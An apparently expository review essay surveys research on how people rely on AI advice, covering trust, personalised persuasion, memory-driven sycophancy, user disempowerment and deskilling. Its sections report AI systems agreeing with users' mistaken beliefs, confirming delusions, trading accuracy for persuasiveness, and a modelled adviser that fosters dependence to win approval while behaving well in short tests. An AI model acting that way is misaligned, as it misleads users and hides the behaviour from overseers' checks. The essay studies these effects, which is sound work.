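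In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. In the third experiment, participants who received payment and feedback had no such advantage. They solved 63.3% with the chatbot available and 64.2% without it. They might have done better by checking more of its answers, since checking that a bat and a ball add up to $1.10 takes a few seconds. But seven puzzles gave them little time to learn how unreliable it was. Someone who opened the chat four times would have seen about two wrong answers, which may not outweigh years of good experience with chatbots.

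Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The chatbot was indeed unreliable on those questions, but participants could act only on what they believed about it. Someone who is 76% confident in an answer has good reason to give it, even if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. If she made a mistake, it was being so confident in a chatbot's answers about film costumes.

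In other settings, wrong advice seldom misleads people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. When a team's first answer was right, wrong advice misled it only 1.7% of the time, possibly because the team had started with its own answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, but when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team passed up correct help 64.5% of the time.

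The best evidence that people's trust is not purely reasonable comes from changes that should have made little difference. Confident wording such as "definitely" made people less likely to report mistakes, though it does not make a faulty argument any better. People also used their own information less when they saw reasoning about a candidate's education, which reveals nothing about personality fit. These effects were about two to seven percentage points, much smaller than the changes in accuracy and confidence in the experiments with secretly wrong advice. Misplaced but understandable trust may explain much of the difference.

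A better test would vary the AI's accuracy and tell people what it is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show whether people rely on the AI appropriately. Researchers could repeat the film quiz with the same payments and penalties, but give some people a chatbot that gets 95% of such questions right and others one that gets 40% right, and tell each group its chatbot's accuracy. People who remember nothing about the film should use the better chatbot's answers but say "I don't know" if they have the worse one, because each of its answers would lose them 2 cents on average. If "I don't know" almost disappeared in both groups, trust in the chatbot's record could not explain it. The researchers could also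 give some people the same answers in plain wording and others in fluent, confident wording. The wording would make no difference to people who relied only on the record.

This would separate reasonable from unreasonable trust, but someone who always accepted the 95% chatbot's answers without thinking would still pass. To find out whether she had stopped thinking, researchers would need to use questions she can check, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle, and occasionally plant a mistake she could recognise. They could first confirm that she finds such mistakes when asked to look for them. If she then missed the same kind of mistake in the chatbot's answers and was just as sure of them, she could have judged those answers but did not.

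## Whether personalised advice steers what people believe

The chatbots in those experiments had no information about their users. Many assistants now use past conversations or a user profile to adapt their answers. Suppose a man asks such an assistant whether he should quit his job. It could select what he sees, for example by describing only people who were glad they quit. It could also fit its arguments to him by bringing up the children he mentioned last week. Or it could agree with him because it has a note that he can't stand his manager.

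### Selecting what a person sees

Most research on selection concerns social media feeds. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that feeds learn mainly from clicks and viewing time, which reflect quick emotional reactions better than considered preferences. Someone who clicks on an angry post gets more angry posts, clicks on some of those, and is then shown even more.

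Lerman offers a theory of how feeds affect people but does not test it with a new experiment. One of the experiments she cites, MusicLab, involved no personalisation. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical runs of the experiment. A song's quality, as rated by a control group, was a poor predictor of its success. The order in which options appear clearly affects what people choose, but MusicLab did not test whether it changes what they believe, or whether a personalised order would have more influence.

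A chatbot also selects what to include in an explanation. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then generated political explanations with and without each student's chat history, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Including the history raised these ratings only when the model could accurately infer the student's politics from it. In those cases, the increase was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least fairly accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's were for 45%. The ratings describe the explanations and don't measure whether any student's views changed.

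### Arguments fitted to the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned each person a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

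People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without that data. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. When GPT-4 did not have the data, the odds were an estimated 21.9% higher than with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents showed no benefit from having the data.

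The 81.2% figure combines any benefit of personal data with GPT-4's general skill at debating. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's benefit. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but the researchers later found a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the advantage from the data at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

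Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They tried three kinds of personalisation: telling the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that included such information, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, raising the average shift from 8.34 points under a basic instruction to 10.60.

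These findings are compatible, because Salvi and colleagues could not have detected an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. That effect, 0.43 percentage points, is less than 0.02 of a point on the 1-to-5 scale Salvi and colleagues used. Their comparison of personalised GPT-4 with human opponents had a margin of error of 0.24 points either way. They had only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions.

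The settings also differed in ways that could make personal data more useful in one of them. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for evidence. Conversations in the British experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and a model could make more than 25 factual claims in a single conversation. Perhaps a well-chosen appeal matters more when a debater can say very little.

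Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of AI-written appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If an assistant mistakes his sister's children for the man's own and mentions them to persuade him, it may lose his trust.

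So an assistant doesn't need to know much about the man to persuade him. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between their experimental conditions, and that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A month after talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o, people kept about two-fifths of their original change in opinion.

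### Five days of personalised advice

Studying how people get used to an adviser takes more than one conversation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, another received summaries of them, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

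On the last day, participants had to submit plausible new uses for a household object, and the AI's suggestions included some impossible ones. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was an exploratory finding among many comparisons.

After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise replies were the likely cause. Over the following days, people in all three groups became slightly more willing to take advice. They also felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent.

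Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. Their experiment provides better evidence about personalisation than about repeated exposure, because it compared personalised chatbots with an ordinary one but had no group that didn't talk to a chatbot. Some of the changes over time may therefore have come from participants growing used to the study and its questionnaires. The experiment also lasted only five days, while people use these products for months or years.

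### Agreement with what a person already thinks

An assistant can strengthen a user's belief without arguing for it, by agreeing whenever the user expresses it. A sycophantic assistant with memory can agree with more of the user's opinions, because it may know them before the user states them.

Jain and colleagues also tested this with the students' chat histories. They gave assistants posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, then had a language model judge whether each reply said that the person had done anything wrong. When the assistant also received a short profile drawn from a student's chats, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Even an invented conversation raised agreement by 9% for Gemini and 15% for a Llama model, so knowledge of the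 user explains only part of the effect. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked at cases where the user is mistaken. They generated conversations in which a user defends a wrong answer to a scientific or medical question, or a principle that would excuse an action most people consider immoral. Commercial memory software then turned each conversation into short notes, and a model answered the original question with the notes in view. The researchers considered only questions that the model had answered correctly without any history, and counted how often it switched to the answer the user's mistake suggested. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

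| What the model received | Switched to the user's mistake: moral questions | Switched to the user's mistake: science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way the software shortens conversations. If a user says that lying to a friend is fine and the assistant explains why it isn't, the notes may record only the user's opinion. With Mem0, the model changed its answer on about 42% of moral questions even when the assistant had challenged the user's view. The rate fell to 7% when the user had also admitted the mistake.

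Memory also made models follow users who were right. When a model had first answered a moral question wrongly and the notes contained the user's correct view, it changed to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time. Whether the notes help therefore depends on how often the user is right, and a user who is often right needs the assistant's opinion less. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced the problem by keeping the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes or by summarising the whole exchange. Their conversations were artificial, and they tested memory software that companies add to a model, which may work differently from the memory in a consumer chatbot. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that the effect of personalisation also depends on the model's role.

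None of this shows that agreement changes what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues cite one experiment in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict, and another in which repeated sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives. They also cite evidence that people often reject moral advice if the AI justifies it badly. The man who wants to quit may enjoy being told he is right and still notice that the assistant has given him no good reason.

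### Signs of influence in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Under this definition, someone who defers to an assistant is not disempowered if her beliefs stay accurate and she acts on her own values.

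A researcher can't read a person's true values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case of reality distortion, for example, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him. In a severe case of action distortion, the user hands over many personal decisions and lets the assistant write messages to a partner or relative, which he sends unchanged. Anthropic published these approximate rates in a summary of the study:

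| Type of potential disempowerment | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that may not fit the person's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper, or 9.5% according to Anthropic's summary, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

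The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people had sent messages Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message may never return to the chat to mention it.

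Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with the user. It seldom invented false information. Users usually asked for its verdict, and many built on the answer with more elaborate claims. This pattern fits the laboratory evidence on sycophancy, but the study did not compare conversations with and without memory, so it can't show whether personalisation contributed.

The severe rates are also uncertain because severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is not precise enough to rule out that error rate. They present their results as a broad picture of one company's users and say rates at other companies may differ substantially.

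Users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations.

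### A model of growing reliance

If people approve of answers that increase their reliance, a system trained to win approval might learn to make them more reliant. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies this possibility mathematically. In his model, an adviser can only send messages, and ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice. After each round of advice, the share becomes

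ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round. The adviser's message converts a fraction η of the person's remaining independent behaviour, 1 − ε, into reliance. Flattering messages that encourage dependence have a high η, and a plain, helpful answer has an η of zero.

Suppose a driver follows her navigation app on 10% of her turns, so ε = 0.10. In each round, she starts following the app on 10% of the turns she had been choosing herself (η = 0.10) and stops following it on 5% of the turns where she had relied on it (δ = 0.05). After one round, ε is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185. It reaches 0.257 after two rounds and about 0.56 after ten. Growth slows as fewer independent turns remain, and ε levels off near 0.67, where the reliance gained in each round equals the reliance lost. The general formula for this limit is η/(η + δ). If the app stopped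 encouraging reliance (η = 0), ε would shrink by 5% a round.

Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded for approval would encourage reliance. He assumes that a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval now. But a person who relies on the adviser questions it less, so she gives its later messages more approval. Encouraging reliance therefore increases the adviser's total approval only if she uses it long enough for the later gains to outweigh the initial loss.

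In his numerical example, reliance builds more slowly (η = 0.01) and never fades within a session. The first dependence-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and adds 0.01 units to every later round. The adviser values approval 5% less for each round of delay. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later gains are worth about 0.097 in total, which is less than the initial loss, so the adviser gives its best answers. With 16 rounds, they are worth about 0.102, and it starts to encourage reliance. Different assumptions would move the threshold or remove it. If the adviser valued approval more than about 9% less for each round of delay, the gains from encouraging reliance would never exceed the loss, however long the relationship lasted. But the example suggests that a developer could test an assistant in short conversations, see no problem, and release a product that behaves differently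 over months.

The thumbs-up data give some support to the assumption that reliance increases approval. However, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make such answers much more or less common. At least for single replies, this kind of training would neither reward an assistant for encouraging dependence nor discourage it from doing so.

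Oberman compares three safeguards by how well they protect what a person could still achieve for herself if the adviser turned against her:

- **A check at launch** gives no lasting protection. The adviser may have little influence when a regulator approves it and then gain more through messages that each look harmless.
- **A cap on ε** limits how much control the person can lose. In Oberman's simplest example, a cap of 0.2 means that the adviser can deprive her of at most 20% of what she could have secured alone. The adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.
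- **Regular memory resets** remove the incentive to build reliance if they come often enough, because the investment never pays off. They don't limit how much influence the adviser has within a session.

Neither a cap nor a reset undoes harm that has already happened. If the man quits because of bad advice, wiping the assistant's memory will not get his job back. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset erases information that made the advice useful. Resets would be easy to carry out, but a cap would be much harder because a developer sees what people type and seldom what they do afterwards.

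Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out an important way of using advice. In each round, the person either follows the adviser's recommendation or does what she would have done anyway. But a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. Someone who uses advice this way may be constantly influenced by it and still become better at deciding for herself. The model also assumes that the person's wants stay the same and that she keeps her ability to find her way without advice.

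In this model, even a perfectly benevolent adviser reduces the person's power, because she could no longer protect herself if it stopped being benevolent. This loss will seem odd to those who care mainly about good results, but natural to those who think a person must keep control of the decision, since they want her to be able to refuse bad advice rather than rely on luck to get good advice.

### Developers' rules and whether models follow them

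In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or always agree with them. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often use such documents to generate training data.

The rules leave room for judgement. If the man asks for a straight answer about his job, an assistant that replies only with questions may be respecting his autonomy or just being unhelpful. It could instead tell him what it thinks, give the best reasons against its view, and ask what matters most to him.

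The disempowerment study partly measures whether Claude behaves as Anthropic intends. An assistant that helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives gets the study's best rating for value judgements. But the researchers rated the risk to users and did not check conversations against the constitution. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic. Oberman also cites HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark of how well assistants support users' agency.

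Compliance in single conversations would not be enough evidence, because Oberman's adviser behaves well in short relationships and badly in long ones. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, but also that its safeguards mainly examine individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. To find those patterns, researchers would have to follow the same users across many conversations with memory switched on, and compare the assistant's behaviour in the first week with its behaviour months later. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could at least start by applying them to their own assistants.

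## Whether reliance on AI weakens unaided skill

Oberman's model assumes that a driver who relies on her navigation app could still find her way without it, but she might not be able to. She may pay less attention to the streets while the app is on. After years of this, she may get lost on a route she used to know, which would be deskilling. Her son, who has used the app since his first driving lesson, may never have learned the route.

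Each of these effects needs different evidence. Researchers can show that a tool reduces effort by studying people while they use it. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the tool before and after they have relied on it. To show that people never acquired a skill, researchers have to compare them with similar learners who practised unaided.

### Less effort while the tool is present

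*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 836 people completed short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, either alone or with GPT-4o. Another 401 people only predicted how long the tasks would take. They expected AI to save about 69 seconds per task, but on average it saved no significant amount of time. It made the harder tasks about 26 seconds faster and the easy ones no faster. People who used AI rated the tasks as less effortful, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake this ease for speed.

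GPT-4o took about three seconds to reply. People spent the rest of their time writing prompts and reading answers, so a faster model alone would save little time. Nobody tested the participants' skills afterwards, but the experiment suggests that people may give up practice to save time without actually saving any.

A brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT also mainly measured effort. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) recounts that students who wrote essays with AI showed less activity in brain networks linked to creativity and cognitive control, remembered less of what they had written, and felt less ownership of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou cites the study as evidence on whether skills decline after exposure to AI. But writers have less to do when a chatbot supplies sentences,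 so lower brain activity is expected, and forgetting those sentences is not a loss of ability. A final session, in which chatbot users wrote unaided, came closer to testing lasting effects. However, only 18 of the 54 participants completed it, and some of them had switched from writing alone to using the chatbot.

### Worse performance after the AI is removed

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 available and others with no AI. Those with GPT-5 then lost access to it without warning, and everyone answered three more questions unaided. The table shows the results for those three questions.

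| Experiment | Solved: never had AI | Solved: had just lost AI | Skipped: never had AI | Skipped: had just lost AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI who were bad at fractions could pass by copying its answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

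In each experiment, extra skipped questions account for about half of the gap. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so some may have been able to solve a problem but unwilling to try just after losing the AI. Liu and colleagues consider this reluctance a real harm, because people who give up learn less. But they tested people immediately after removing the AI, and the reluctance might have passed within an hour.

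Some of the gap may also come from missed practice. People without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many of those with AI had copied the answers. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference does not prove that hints are safer. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an AI that made users try first would avoid the loss.

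### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used the software only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

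A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors may therefore have spent less time on each one, but the researchers had no data on this, an omission that Zhou also criticises. The patients also differed between the periods, and although adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result, the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had needed a colonoscopy. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which might partly be chance, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three.

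The results with the software on also raise doubts. In those examinations the doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time, less often than they had unaided a few months earlier, although randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. The software may have helped less in Poland, or the difference may be chance, but the low figure could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Data from similar centres that did not introduce AI that winter would have helped settle this.

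*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
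| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so they might have been expected to improve anyway. If AI had slowed their learning, their results could have stayed the same instead of improving. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so it can't show how much they would have improved without it.

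Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. But the Norwegian trial recorded no unaided examinations during the AI phase, so it did not measure whether doctors lost skill during that phase and later recovered it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline over three years after doctors started using AI, although growing experience could have hidden a loss.

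### Skills that people never acquire

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they started using the software, but the nearly one thousand students at a Turkish high school whom Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* were still learning mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 and had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students practised problems and then took an exam without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and the rest with only their textbook and notes.

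Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with only the textbook, but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the tutor version did 127% better in practice but about the same in the exam, so withholding answers seems to have prevented the harm. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students often copied solutions from the ordinary chatbot and did not think they had learned any less.

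These exams came straight after practice. In an experiment that Choudhuri and colleagues describe, Barcaui tested undergraduates several weeks after they studied. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse.

Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent studying word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% for high school students and did not detectably change for fifth-graders.

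Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at a college placement test on the same platform. Students' odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. The 25% drop is enough to lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. A worse curriculum would have lowered results in both settings, so students' use of chatbots is the most likely explanation. However, the researchers did not observe who used AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%.

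AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some students, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead and wrote clearer and more relevant essays unaided. The first test had only five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question per student. Some students broke the rules on that test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

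The Turkish and American results probably differ because the AI replaced different work. In the Turkish mathematics lessons, students prepared for the exam by solving problems, and copying a solution replaced that practice. The American students most often asked AI to explain concepts, and they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. Those who mainly had AI do the work for them wrote better essays at first, but this advantage had disappeared a week later.

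Contractor and Reyes describe a similar contrast in the workplace. In a study by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later unaided test, while another study found that AI helped customer-support agents learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, perhaps because the AI's markers had shown them what to look for, but the study compared only six doctors.

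### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys can include many kinds of AI users, but they seldom show whether AI caused a change. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, which is evidence of reduced effort while people use the tool. Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI tools tended to show weaker critical thinking. Liu and colleagues describe both surveys as correlational.

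Choudhuri and colleagues asked 299 science and engineering students how far they agreed with statements about their study habits and use of AI. In their statistical model, a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection and 0.41 less critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI weakens students' intellectual habits, which then leads them to rely on it more. But students who already dislike reflecting may use AI more, or a heavy workload may both increase AI use and reduce reflection. They acknowledge that they found associations, not causes.

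People also report their own behaviour unreliably. Rismanchian and colleagues cite their earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Surveying the same students every year, starting before they used AI, would at least show whether their habits changed before or after they began using it. But researchers would have to test students without AI to find out whether they can still solve problems alone.

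### Whether a lost skill matters

Even if doctors lose skill, some people would say the loss matters little as long as the software is always available. Few adults mind being slow at long division, and defenders of the extended mind thesis can add that a skill may belong to a person and her tools together. Keeping up an unused skill also takes time. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than without it, and a patient may care more about this than about what the doctor could have found alone.

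This argument works well for calculators, because they almost never make mistakes. In the earlier version of their paper, Bastani and colleagues argue that generative AI is different because its users can't easily predict which tasks it will get wrong. Users therefore have to check its work, which they may be unable to do without the underlying skill. Bastani and colleagues compare this with flying, where the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they can take over safely when it fails.

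A modest loss of skill can turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one. Suppose a hospital's AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A skilled reviewer corrects 60 of these errors but also changes 45 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 85 errors. If she loses some skill and corrects only 40 but still adds 45, 105 errors remain, and patients would be better off without her review. Defenders of deference could conclude that the hospital should drop the review instead of trying to preserve her skill. If the AI's error rate were 1%, even the skilled reviewer would do more harm than good, because at the same rates she would correct 6 errors and add about 50.

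But someone has to establish that the AI is that accurate and notice if it gets worse. A laboratory can examine the polyps a doctor removes, but not those that both she and the software overlooked. To find out how many polyps the software misses, a hospital needs people who can find them without it, or another AI whose errors someone has measured. A health service could have a small group of doctors keep practising without the software and let the others rely on it. That would cost less than keeping every doctor in practice, but the service would still have to train new doctors to work unaided as members of the group retire.

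Some skills are also the basis for others. Liu and colleagues point out that students need to master fractions before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions for them. Losing skill is a further concern for people who think a human must make the final decision, because a doctor who can't judge a scan unaided has little basis for rejecting the software's result, even if she has the authority to do so.

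### A trial that would settle the question

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm that doctors lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. But if lost skill returns slowly, doctors who start with AI will carry the loss into their period without AI, and the measured difference between the two periods will be too small.

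A better trial might randomly assign many centres to work with or without AI for two years. Researchers would test all the doctors unaided at the start and every few months, then remove the AI and keep testing for at least another six months. The centres without AI would show how doctors' skills change without it, and the final months would show whether any lost skill comes back.

Researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half as large. In practice they would need more, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike. Testing doctors on recorded examinations in which experts had already located the polyps would be easier and would not put patients at risk.

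To study chatbots, researchers could follow students through a school year, giving some no AI, others a chatbot that answers questions, and the rest a chatbot that gives only hints. They would test the students unaided at the end of the year and again several months later. Some test questions should include an AI's worked solution with a mistake in it. If students who had used the answering chatbot solved fewer problems alone than the other students but found just as many of the AI's mistakes, there would be less reason to worry about the skill they had lost.

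## Whether showing uncertainty and reasons helps people judge AI advice

People who lack the skill or time to check everything an AI produces would benefit from knowing which answers to check. Developers can help by showing how likely an answer is to be wrong, or by giving reasons that people can examine.

### How a system can estimate its own uncertainty

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a bridge opened, and it answers 1932. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If "1932" had a probability of 0.55, the developer could report the answer as 55% certain. This works best for very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In a longer answer, a word may have a low probability only because the model could have phrased the same fact differently. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and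 colleagues, 2026) adds that training on people's ratings can distort these probabilities, and that companies often restrict access to them.

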